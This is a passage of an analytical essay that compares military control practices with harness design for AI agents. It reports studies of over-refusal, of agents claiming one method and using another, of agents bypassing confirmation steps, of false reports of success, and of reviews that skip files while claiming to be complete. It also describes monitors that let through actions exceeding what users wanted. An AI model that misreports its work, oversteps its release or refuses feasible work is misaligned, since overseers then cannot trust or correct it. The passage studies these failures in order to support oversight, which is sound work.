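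Each fix can also make a model refuse requests it could have carried out, which Tang and colleagues call over-refusal. The table shows the change each fix produced, in percentage points.

| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Feasible requests refused, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the limits | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Capability card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

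Stating the limits helped only when the model had no tools. When it had a scheduler, the same kind of description did not change the failure rate. The card nearly eliminated failures when models had no tools, but it also made them refuse reminders they could have set. Checking and rewriting replies did best on both counts, but it needs a second model to read every reply.

None of these fixes reliably makes the agent set the alarm. The rewriting step changes only the words, so if the agent says "I'll warn you at 0330" without setting an alarm, the step replaces the promise with an honest statement that no warning is arranged. The officer is better off knowing this, but still has no warning. A harness could also hold back any promise of a later action until the scheduler has the matching entry.

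The harness should also check the content of the entry. Tang and colleagues counted a promise as anchored if the agent called a suitable tool, whatever time or message it entered. An alarm set for 0330 UTC would have passed, but at a base three hours ahead of UTC it would go off at 0630 local time, long after the convoy had left. Even a correctly set alarm only wakes the agent, which can't tell whether a warning is needed unless it can also read the escort's position or status.

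If the order is already in fields, code can set the alarm from the accepted condition and deadline, just as dispatch software can run the accepted order. The model then only has to interpret what it finds at 0330.

### Agreeing to a method and using another

A tasker often cares how an agent does a job as well as whether it finishes. An auditor might want every file opened, or an intelligence officer might want names removed from a report before anybody analyses it. The agent can act on such an instruction at once, so it is able to keep a promise to follow it, but it can still do the job another way.

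*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what agents said about their method with their tool-call logs. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files and could either open them one at a time or use a batch tool that covered them all in one call. Under the default wording, the agents agreed to open the files one at a time in at least 90 percent of sessions but did so in none of the 60. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, agreed in all ten of its sessions and used the batch tool every time.

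These numbers show that an agent's account of its method can be wrong, but they are weaker evidence that agents break explicit orders. In Shin's opening example, a user tells the agent to open each file individually, without scripts or other agents. But the paper summarises the experiment's default wording only as "check these files", and a batch call is a reasonable way to obey that.

Another version of the request included the words "do NOT batch read", which is much closer to a standing restriction. The table shows the average share of files each model opened individually, over ten sessions per wording.

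| Model | Default wording | Explicit ban on batch reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% |

An explicit ban worked well with four models and hardly at all with the other two. GPT-4o mini followed it every time, while the larger GPT-4o never opened files individually. A tasker therefore can't assume that a restriction one model follows will work with another, even one from the same company. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better, but a unit that changes its model should test its restrictions again.

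Compliance also depends on where the instruction appears. In another experiment, agents complied 26 percent of the time when the instruction was in a tool's description, and 65 percent when several parts of the input repeated it. The wording still had about four times as much effect as the position.

Agents followed some instructions much less often than others. Shin asked the same six models to find and mask personal data in a document before analysing the rest. They followed this sequence in only 4 percent of sessions, even though no batch tool was available. When told to record a reason for each decision, they complied in 97 percent.

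Shin attributes the difference to how developers train models. Human raters compare written answers, and a recorded reason makes an answer look better, while masking the data first doesn't visibly improve it. Shin also offers a proof that a reward based only on text must leave such a gap. The proof doesn't cover training that rewards what agents do with their tools. But rewarding only the result would leave much of the problem unsolved, because an analysis can be correct whether or not the agent masked the names first.

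One result does not fit this explanation well. Telling the agents that the deadline was tomorrow, which should encourage shortcuts, raised individual reading from zero to between 30 and 100 percent, depending on the model. Perhaps any sign that the job is important makes an agent more careful. Ten sessions per model and wording are too few to settle the question, and a single author ran all the experiments.

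The study is more convincing on whether readers can tell if an agent followed the procedure. Nine people without expert training judged this from the agents' final answers. The majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed it. Guessing among the three possible verdicts would have got about five right, so the readers seem to have distrusted honest answers too. Language models that judged the same answers were right at most 60 percent of the time, while software that scored the tool-call log agreed with a reference judgment at least 95 percent of the time.

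Shin argues that no reader, human or machine, could do this reliably from the text alone. The proof assumes that any of the agent's behaviour that the words fail to predict is unrelated to them, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. But a careless answer may well reveal that the agent skipped a file. The practical advice doesn't depend on the proof, since the harness already has the log and code can count the files the agent opened.

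### Restrictions that last

The ban on Route Amber applies until the truck reaches Cedar. An agent can't anchor a promise to obey it the way it anchors a reminder, because no tool call can ensure that a road goes unused. The nearest equivalent is a harness that rejects any route containing Amber. Shin's experiment on removing tools suggests that blocking a forbidden method helps but doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the required one. Without the batch tool, the average share of files read individually rose from zero to 75 percent, but Llama 3.3 still read only 24 percent of them that way.

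The harness can enforce the order of required steps instead of relying on the agent's promise. For example, it could lock the analysis tool until the masking tool has run. This works only for steps that involve a tool, so the harness can't easily enforce an instruction such as "consider whether the escort has enough fuel".

Software developers also give their agents lasting instructions, in files that the agent loads at the start of each session. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow these instructions in real projects, using files from 268 software repositories and 6,541 changes that GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex had made while the files were in force. One language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a small program to check each one. The agents had not acknowledged the instructions, so the results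 show how far agents follow a written standing order when nobody asks for a wilco.

On average, agents followed an instruction in about 60 percent of the changes to which it applied. They followed 54 percent of the instructions every time and 37 percent never, with only 8 percent in between. If that split is real, a few trials would show a tasker which standing orders an agent ignores, and the harness could enforce those.

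Part of the split may come from the measurements, though. A quarter of the instructions applied to only one change, so their rate had to be either 0 or 100 percent. Among instructions that applied to at least five changes, 86 percent were still at one extreme or the other. A bigger worry is that only 71 percent of the 94 checking programs Voria and colleagues inspected checked what the instruction said. Some treated an example from the file, such as a particular file name, as a strict requirement, which almost every change would fail. Others passed any change in which they found nothing relevant. The first fault can create false "nevers" and the second false "always" results, so the true pattern could be less extreme.

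Many instructions could not be checked from the finished work. "Run the linter", an order to use a program that looks for faults in code, is clear, but the changed files don't show whether the agent ran it. In a sample that people had reviewed, about half of the clear and practical instructions could not be checked this way. Likewise, if an agent must check a route with the engineers before sending a truck, the dispatch entry will look the same whether or not it did, so the harness needs to record the check.

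Among the larger groups of instructions, agents complied least with those about the development process, such as how to organise the work. Average compliance was 34 percent, compared with 64 percent for instructions about details of the code. The test included only 50 process instructions, and the difference was no longer statistically reliable once instructions with little evidence were removed. Still, the pattern agrees with Shin's finding that agents often neglect steps that leave little trace in the result.

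### Why a usable "unable" matters

If an agent answers "will comply" to every order, the tasker cannot tell from its answers which orders it can carry out. Suppose a staff officer gives an agent 100 orders, 20 of which are impossible with its tools. If the agent accepts all 100, the officer cannot identify the 20 impossible ones. Suppose another agent refuses those 20 and also wrongly refuses 12 that it could have carried out. The officer then has to reassign those 12 unnecessarily, but every order the agent accepted is at least possible.

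The 12 wrong refusals match a rate that Tang and colleagues measured for Qwen3.5, which, with a scheduler available, refused 15 percent of the requests it could have served. The table compares the models, with figures as percentages of replies.

| Model | Failed, no tools | Failed, with a scheduler | Refused a feasible request, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 38% | 17% | 9% |
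| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 60% | 19% | 3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4% | 3% | 0% |

Among the small models, Llama promised freely when it had no tools, but it was also the most likely to use a scheduler when it had one. Qwen and Gemma were more careful without tools, but they kept refusing even when they had a tool that could do the job. These models seem to generally tend towards accepting or refusing, and they adjust only partly to the tools they have. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better both with and without tools, so the trade-off is avoidable.

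How cautious a tasker should want an agent to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the agent refuses the 0330 warning at 2200, the officer can spend a few minutes arranging for the night clerk to telephone the escort. If the agent makes an empty promise, the officer discovers the problem only when the convoy is at the gate without an escort, too late to arrange the call. A few unnecessary refusals are therefore acceptable for a warning. But if an agent refuses too many things it can do, people will start to argue with its refusals or stop reading them, and may then push it into accepting an order that it can't carry out.

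A refusal is also a claim, and the harness can often check it. If an agent replies that it can't set reminders, code can look at its list of tools, find the scheduler and send the order back for another attempt. This is easier than testing a promise, because the tool list already exists when the agent replies. A refusal that depends on the situation is harder to check. If the agent says no road reaches Cedar by 0600, somebody has to look at the map.

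If each part of the convoy order has its own code, the agent can move the departure, notify the escort and answer "unable" only to the warning. It should also give the reason, so the officer knows whether the agent could do the job if given the position feed ("no access to the escort's position") or whether the job needs a person or a different agent ("no scheduler").

An agent may also be unsure whether it can comply. With a scheduler available, GPT-6.1 Sol asked a question before acting in roughly a third of its replies, for example about the time of a reminder. Asking is sensible, but nothing is arranged until the user answers. An officer who reads only the first line, takes it for an acceptance and goes to bed will get no warning. The harness should therefore treat a question like the pilot's STANDBY and alert the officer, or whoever is on duty, if no answer arrives in time.

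## Positive control of weapons release and of agent actions

An agent that answers "will comply" usually starts work at once, so a mistake can take effect before the tasker has finished reading the reply. For irreversible actions, armed forces use a stricter rule called positive control. The receiver may not act until someone with the authority sends an explicit order, and the receiver must be able to authenticate the order, meaning check that it came from that person.

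### Bombers that turned back

In the late 1950s, US Air Force leaders feared that a Soviet attack would destroy their bombers on the ground. The State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a declassified paper from 1958, explains that early warning was marginal, the government had no way to decide quickly, and nobody had the authority to launch the bombers on alert. Launching them at the first sign of attack would save them, but the warning could be false. The Air Force therefore proposed "Fail Safe", under which bombers could take off early but would not fly on to their targets unless someone specifically told them to. A launch on a false alarm would use fuel but would not start a war.

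The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, describes an early trial in which B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew around the clock from Loring Air Force Base in Maine, over Canada and Greenland, from September to December 1958. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, frequently radioed the crews messages that needed no answer. A different form of the same message would have committed them to combat. Crews that did not receive a "go code" stayed in their orbits.

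This arrangement was still subject to the two generals problem, because headquarters could not be sure that a go code would arrive. But a lost message left a bomber circling, which was the safer failure. The routine messages presumably also reassured crews that their radios worked, though a crew with a dead radio still had orders not to attack.

Crews had to establish that an order to proceed was valid, because a false order would defeat the rule. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes this check alongside a "two-person concept", under which nobody with access to nuclear weapons works alone. Each missile launch centre also monitored another centre's missiles, and a crew miles away could stop a launch that nobody had ordered.

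Positive control can block an action that the commander wants. If an attack had destroyed headquarters before it sent the go code, the bombers would have turned back even in a real war. Scholars of nuclear command describe a conflict between ensuring that weapons always work when ordered and ensuring that they never work otherwise. Some call the first aim "positive control" and the second "negative control", whereas Strategic Air Command used "positive control" for the rule that kept its bombers circling while they waited for the go code.

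### Control by veto

The alternative to positive control is control by veto, in which the action goes ahead unless someone stops it. Suppose an agent tells the supply officer that a truck will leave at 0430 unless the officer objects, and the link between them loses one message in ten. One in ten objections will never arrive, and the truck will leave against the officer's wishes. Under positive control, the same link loses one in ten permissions, and a truck that should have left stays where it is. If the officer falls asleep without replying, the truck leaves under a veto and stays under positive control.

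Neither rule suits every action. The staff officer's 0330 warning should go out without anyone's permission, because it would be useless if it had to wait for a sleeping officer's approval. Positive control makes sense when a wrong action would do more harm than no action.

Military writers often say that a person who must approve each attack is "in the loop", and that one who supervises and can intervene is "on the loop". The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, instead calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, according to DefenseScoop (2023), is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." An operator-supervised weapon does the same but lets the operator stop it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, complains that people routinely confuse these categories.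 The distinction matters because, if the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval holds fire, while one that the operator can only veto goes ahead with the attack.

A veto also needs somebody watching, because an operator can't veto an action that nobody sees coming. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October GAO survey of officials on 10 military AI projects, including ones that identify targets. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage.

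### Clearance in close air support

Close air support, in which aircraft attack targets near friendly troops, uses both kinds of control within a few minutes. A joint terminal attack controller, usually on the ground with the troops, directs the attack. US joint doctrine sets out the sequence.

The controller first gives the crew a short, fixed-order briefing that includes the target's elevation, description and location, and the direction and distance of the nearest friendly troops. The crew reads back the critical items, namely the elevation, the location and any restrictions, such as a required direction of attack. If the weapon steers itself to coordinates, the crew should read them from the aircraft's system or the weapon, not from handwritten notes, so that the controller hears the coordinates the bomb will actually use. An air traffic controller gets a similar check by seeing the altitude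 a pilot has selected. The controller and crew may also talk through landmarks until both are satisfied they are looking at the same target.

A correct readback does not permit the crew to attack. The crew must also announce that it is flying towards the target and then receive a separate clearance from the controller. The table shows what the crew may do after each call.

| Controller's call | What the crew may do | If the crew hears nothing more |
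|---|---|---|
| Briefing, followed by a correct readback | Prepare the attack | No weapon release |
| "Continue" | Fly the attack run | No weapon release |
| "Cleared hot" | Release weapons on this run | The attack goes ahead |
| "Cleared to engage" | Make several attacks within set limits | The attacks go ahead |
| "Abort", said three times | Break off the attack | The attack stays cancelled |

Until the controller clears an attack, the crew is under positive control, and silence means they may not release weapons. After clearance, silence lets the attack proceed, and the controller can stop it only by getting an abort through in time, which is control by veto. This period is usually short because "cleared hot" covers one attack. Controllers use "cleared to engage", which lasts longer, when they don't need to control each attack separately.

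### Two strikes

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on a position north of Kandahar that American soldiers shared with their Afghan allies. It killed three American soldiers and, by the first official count, five Afghans. Hamid Karzai, who was about to become Afghanistan's interim leader, was among the injured.

US Central Command investigated, but the best-known explanation comes from a senior defence official who spoke to the Washington Post in March 2002. The air controller had used a handheld satellite navigation receiver to work out the coordinates of a Taliban position. The battery died, and after the controller replaced it, the receiver showed its own location, as designed. The controller did not realise this and passed those coordinates to the bomber.

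Even if the crew had read the coordinates back perfectly, the controller would have heard the same figures that were on the receiver's screen and found nothing wrong. The clearance was also genuine, since it came from the person entitled to give it. Comparing the coordinates with a fact from another source, such as the troops' own position, could have exposed the error. Software that measured the distance between the target and the nearest friendly unit would have returned a figure close to zero.

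In the attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz on 3 October 2015, the controller gave an AC-130 gunship the correct coordinates for its target. American special forces were supporting Afghan troops who wanted to strike a building that the Taliban had reportedly taken over. According to the American investigation, which General John Campbell summarised that November and Central Command published in redacted form in April 2016, the aircraft had moved away from its normal orbit after the crew believed that a missile had been fired at it. From that distance, the coordinates pointed its sensors at an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched the controller's description and chose the hospital, about 450 metres from the real target.

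When the gunship returned to its original orbit, the sensors lined up with the right building, but the crew stayed with the one they had already chosen. The controller could not see either building. About a minute before opening fire, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. Staff there had a list of protected sites that included the hospital, but nobody checked the coordinates against it.

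The gunship began firing at 2:08 a.m. At 2:20, the aid organisation called an American officer at Bagram to say that its hospital was under attack. Headquarters did not realise the mistake until 2:37, after the gunship had stopped firing. The attack killed 42 people. Central Command disciplined 16 service members and concluded that some of them had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, though not intentionally.

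The crew's message to headquarters and the telephone call each gave someone a chance to veto the attack. Both contained true information, but the people who received it did not connect it with the strike in time to stop it. A computer could have compared the coordinates with the protected list in a fraction of a second, but this could have prevented the strike only if somebody had set the computer to block firing until the comparison was complete.

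Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked in a June letter how the Pentagon's revised weapons policy would prevent friendly fire involving autonomous weapons or systems that only recommend targets. He also feared that an adversary could trigger an incident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

### US policy in 2026

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require positive control of each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the research institute CSIS, noted before the January 2023 revision that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor contains the phrase "human in the loop". A military organisation that wants to build an autonomous weapon must pass a senior review or qualify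 for an exemption, and cyber weapons are exempt. The revision kept this approach. A commander can therefore exercise the required judgment by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on, and let the weapon select individual targets.

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, contrasts the wording of the American standard with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

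The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive and ordered a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but no new version appears to have been publicly announced by late October, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

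Congress may settle more of the details. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require autonomous weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. Developers would also have to keep records of how a weapon selected its targets. The operator controls mostly let operators veto attacks, and Liang's summary mentions no requirement that an operator release each one. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. The two chambers had not agreed on a final bill when the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* appeared in October.

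Most AI agents in a headquarters fall outside the directive, because an agent that drafts a plan or a list of targets is not a weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House draft would extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change".

Nuclear weapons have a stricter standard, though its legal basis has changed. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the US to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. In the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out those decisions. The Biden administration's 2024 rules for AI in national security were stricter and barred agencies from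 using AI to remove the human. Trump's June memorandum rescinded those rules. Its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but the classified annex it provides for may.

The Senate draft would categorically prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, as a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Under the draft, a president could therefore make the decision personally but base it on AI-generated target options.

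### Holding an agent's action

A harness can apply positive control to an agent more strictly than a controller can to a pilot. A pilot without clearance can still release a weapon, but an agent's tool call does nothing until the harness runs it.

Suppose the agent in the supply order calls the dispatch software to send the truck at 0430. The harness stores the call without running it and calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly differ if anyone changed the call. It shows the supply officer the stored entries (40 cases, Checkpoint Cedar, 0600 local time, no travel on Route Amber) with a 0415 deadline for release. If the officer releases the action, the harness records the officer's name, the time and the hash. Just before running the call, the harness recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the recorded one and that the release is unexpired and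 unused. It then marks the release as used and runs the call.

If the agent changes 40 cases to 60, the hash no longer matches and the officer has to release the new version. If the officer doesn't answer by 0415, the harness drops the action and notifies both the agent and the night clerk. The agent must not treat the lack of an answer as a reason to find another way to carry out the action.

A release has to expire, as a data link clearance does. If the unit at Cedar moves away at 0200, a release given at 2200 the previous evening will send the water to an empty checkpoint. A shorter time limit reduces this risk, but the officer then has to be awake later. The harness can also check a few conditions in code just before the agent acts, such as whether Cedar is still on the list of open checkpoints.

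An exact release can be too narrow. Under the arrangement described earlier, the agent could take another road if the bridge on Route Birch closed, as long as it met the deadline and avoided Amber. To allow this, the harness would leave the route out of the hashed entries and check it separately against the ban on Amber. This resembles "cleared to engage", which permits several attacks within stated limits. The limits then define what the agent is authorized to do, so code must be able to check them. An instruction like "use a sensible route" would leave the model to infer the limits.

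The release must also reach the harness by a path the agent can't write to. If the harness accepted an email saying "approved", the agent or an outsider could send one. A button in a program that only the officer can log in to is safer. The hold has to cover every tool that could cause the action. An agent that can't run the dispatch software but can send messages might ask the motor sergeant to send the truck, and the sergeant would probably do it. The simplest remedy is for the motor pool to demand a release number as well.

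MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a related rule for software. Under Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified, and a human must review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Whether this amounts to positive control depends on the tools. It does if the system that stores the code blocks any change without a recorded approval. If developers are only told to get approval, a busy developer can forget, and the change can go in without it.

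### A benchmark of held actions

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a harness of this kind for customer service. An agent had to handle requests such as disputing a bank charge, in 120 tasks across banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. It could prepare a draft but not submit it. A second language model played the customer. It was given the true facts and confirmed a draft only if the main entries matched them. The harness linked the confirmation to the draft by a hash and then submitted the draft. If the agent corrected the draft, the customer had to confirm again.

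Yu and colleagues gave each run two scores, one for whether the right result ended up in the records and one for whether the agent followed the required procedure, such as telling a bank customer where to send a written confirmation. They also compared this arrangement with one in which the agent, GPT-5.4, submitted the draft itself.

| Who submits the draft | Right result | Right result and right procedure |
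|---|---|---|
| Harness, after confirmation | 64.2% | 20.8% |
| Agent | 67.5% | 0.8% |
| Agent, without the checks on submission | 67.5% | 18.3% |

Much of the fall from 20.8 to 0.8 percent comes from the scoring. One check failed any run in which the agent submitted the draft itself, even if it had permission to do so. When Yu and colleagues dropped all the checks on how submission happened, the agent's score rose to 18.3 percent, and the remaining difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

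Holding the action still seems to have made a difference. When Yu and colleagues removed all the checks on submission, 22 of the 120 runs passed, but only nine passed when they removed just the ban on direct submission. The other 13 did everything else right but failed the remaining submission checks, which included whether the customer had confirmed before submission and whether the submitted entries matched the confirmed ones. Positive control exists to guarantee those two things. An agent that submits for itself therefore seems to skip or mishandle confirmation fairly often, while performing about as well on its other duties.

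The paper's account of the comparison seems inconsistent. It states that both arrangements used the same recorded runs, without rerunning the agent, but the two have different rates of correct results, which the same runs could not produce. The appendix refers to separate evaluations of direct submission, so the agent probably ran twice.

Holding the action also left most procedural failures in place. Across all seven models, with the harness in control of submission, 582 of 840 runs produced the right result, but 466 of those, or 80 percent, broke at least one rule. In most of these 466 runs, only a language model acting as judge found a violation, and it makes mistakes. An expert who reviewed 120 runs agreed with 83 of the 87 failures the judge reported, but the researchers had used those same runs to adjust the judge, so it may be less accurate on new ones. Some rules came from company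 procedure, not law.

In one insurance case, the agent drafted a request to review a car as a total loss and recorded the notices that the customer was due. After the agent corrected the draft, the customer confirmed the new version and the harness submitted exactly that version. The run still failed, partly because the agent had never checked that the caller had authority to report the claim, and partly because it had not properly attached the earlier notices to the corrected draft. Similarly, in the supply officer's case, if the agent changes the quantity after the engineers have approved the route for a light truck, a new release from the officer doesn't renew the engineers' approval. The harness should cancel every approval that depended on the old version.

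### How readily people approve

People who work with agents get tired and check less thoroughly than the customer in CXBENCH, who compared every entry with the facts. Most of the available figures come from software developers. In 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission.

This figure doesn't show that the users were careless. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. A person who reads every request will approve 99 percent of them, and one who approves without reading will approve 100 percent. The overall approval rate hardly distinguishes the two, so a unit needs to know how often people approve the harmful request. It could measure this by having the harness occasionally show a bad request that it will never run, such as one to send a truck down a banned road. Airport X-ray systems test screeners similarly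 by inserting images of weapons into scans of real bags.

Experienced users also tend to give up positive control. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving each action beforehand (release) towards stopping some of them (veto). That may be reasonable for developers, who can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but a supply officer can't undo sending a truck into an ambush.

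Software can approve requests in a person's place, but it also approves some that it shouldn't. A model Anthropic built to screen Claude Code's actions let through 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The sample is small, and a screener that stops most such actions is probably better than a person who approves everything. Its approval is not a release, though, because nobody with authority over the action has agreed to it.

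The most practical way to keep approvals meaningful is to ask for fewer of them. If the harness holds for approval only actions that are hard to undo or that affect other units, the officer might see three requests a night instead of 300. Each request should show how the action differs from the order the officer accepted, so that a change from 40 cases to 60 stands out.

### What a release record can settle

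When the harness records the release, anyone can later check, without asking the agent, whether an action was authorized. The record shows who released the action, when, and exactly which version.

The record doesn't show whether the order was wise. In December 2001, a perfect log would have shown a valid clearance for the coordinates of the controller's own position. Checks against outside records can catch some errors of this kind, but they can't establish whether Cedar needs the water more than another checkpoint.

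A release also doesn't confirm what the agent said to obtain it. If the agent writes "Cedar reports that it has run out of water", the officer may release 40 more cases without knowing that Cedar's message is two days old and a delivery has arrived since. The harness should show Cedar's message itself, with its date, beside the agent's request. After the truck leaves, the harness has a record that it ran the dispatch call. If the agent then reports "water delivered", neither that record nor the officer's release shows that the water arrived.

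## Completion reports

On a ship's bridge, the officer directing the ship calls "Right fifteen degrees rudder." The helmsman repeats the order and turns the wheel. He watches the rudder angle indicator, which shows the rudder's actual position, and when it reaches 15 degrees he reports, "Rudder is right fifteen degrees." The officer answers "Very well," which closes the exchange.

The helmsman's repetition and his report contain almost the same words, but he repeats what he heard the officer say and reports what he sees on the dial. If a hydraulic pump has failed, he can turn the wheel as far as it goes and the dial will still show the rudder amidships. The officer usually has a dial too, and so will probably catch a careless report quickly. The International Maritime Organization's standard phrases also require the helmsman to report at once if the ship does not respond to the wheel. He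 later reports the new heading from the compass.

An AI agent's "done" sounds like the helmsman's report from the dial, but the agent may not have looked at any dial.

### Why a delivery receipt is not enough

Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark explained in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) why a network can't make this report for the receiver. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, sent back a receipt whenever it delivered a message. The receipt was of little use to the sending program because it didn't show whether the receiver had acted on the message. The receiving computer could crash after delivery but before acting, so only the program responsible for acting can report whether it did.

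Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The first disk may misread the file, a program may garble it in memory, the network may corrupt it, or either computer may crash. A perfect network would remove only one of these dangers. The remedy is to check at the ends. The second computer writes the file, reads it back from its own disk, and calculates a checksum, a number that reveals changes as a hash does. It sends the checksum to the first computer, which compares it with the original's.

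Programmers at MIT assumed that files sent over their network arrived intact, because the network checked every packet on each hop between machines. But one of the intermediate machines occasionally swapped two bytes while a packet sat in its memory, where no check applied. Over time this damaged many source files, and their owners had to repair them by comparing them with old printouts.

Intermediate receipts still save time because they let a sender quickly resend a missing packet. The harness's record of receipt is useful for the same reason, but it can't confirm an outcome, such as a truck having left.

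The argument assumes that the receiving program correctly reports what it did. This is usually fair for ordinary software, because the programmer writes the code to check the database's response before sending a confirmation. A model generates an agent's "done" as text, so no code ensures that a check came first.

The checksum in the file transfer gets around this problem. The receiving computer sends one that the sender can compare with its own, rather than just reporting that it wrote the file. With an agent, code has to calculate the checksum, because a model could write a plausible one without calculating it. The endpoint to check is then the system that holds the result, such as the movement table, and the agent is one more relay to it.

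### False success

How much this matters depends on how often agents falsely report that a task is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a public test in which an agent handles a simulated customer's requests, such as changing flights, processing returns or helping to fix a phone. Software then compares the final state with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs.

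Text rules sorted the failed runs by the agent's closing message. If the message contained a phrase such as "successfully cancelled", the run counted as a false success. If the agent admitted it couldn't do the job or handed the customer to a person, the run counted as an honest failure. Runs whose messages matched both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous. Human labels agreed with the rules in 91.5 percent of 200 runs.

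| Kind of task | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures | False claims among all claims of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 11% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47–48% | about 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

The fourth column gives Advani's headline figures. The last column gives the share of success claims that were false, which is what a tasker who has just read "done" needs to know. It follows from his counts, assuming every successful run also ended with a claim of success. In the airline and retail tasks, roughly one such claim in eight or nine was false.

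The label required only a failed run and a confident message, so some of these agents may have acted, but wrongly, for example by cancelling the wrong reservation. The customer is no better off, but in such cases the agent's transcript may contain no sign of a problem.

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the system. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also act and could see whether the phone now worked. Advani suspects that having this second observer reduced false success, but he calls this a hypothesis because telecom was the only such domain and produced just 15 cases. Telecom may also differ in other ways. In 79 percent of its failures the agent was open about failing, perhaps because it is hard to tell customers that their phone works when they can see that it doesn't. This explanation is close to Advani's, but it would not apply to a customer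 who can check but doesn't.

False successes made up 13 percent of GPT-5.2's failures and 79 percent of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in the runs Advani inspected, it reasoned that the action should have worked but did not check whether it had.

He repeated the study on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for payments, shopping and music. There the agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so the result doesn't depend on interpreting its prose. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, so Advani excluded them. The other two failed and recorded a status 1,879 times, and in 1,425 of those cases (75.8 percent) the status was "success". The models were old and included GPT-4o, but a fixed code, like the "completed" state in an agent protocol, evidently doesn't prevent false reports if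 the model chooses the code.

### Reviews that skip files

Advani's tests have a correct end state, but many staff jobs, such as reading 200 maintenance reports and listing the urgent ones, do not. The tasker can see the list but not whether the agent read every report.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test with five review jobs of 100 to 519 files each. The jobs include a security audit, a set of mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. The prompts asked agents to report how they had scoped the review. Every set of files fitted within each leading model's input limit, so no agent had to skip files for lack of room.

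Software counted a file as touched if a tool result gave the model at least one line found only in that file. This test is lenient, because an agent that saw one line of a 50-line file got credit for the whole file. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final message and any saved report with the list of untouched files.

In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 percent), the agent left at least one file untouched. In 409 of those runs it explicitly claimed that its review was complete, and in another 213 it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, and together they make up 80.4 percent of the incomplete reviews. The table shows results for seven of the twelve models, as percentages of each model's 100 runs.

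| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
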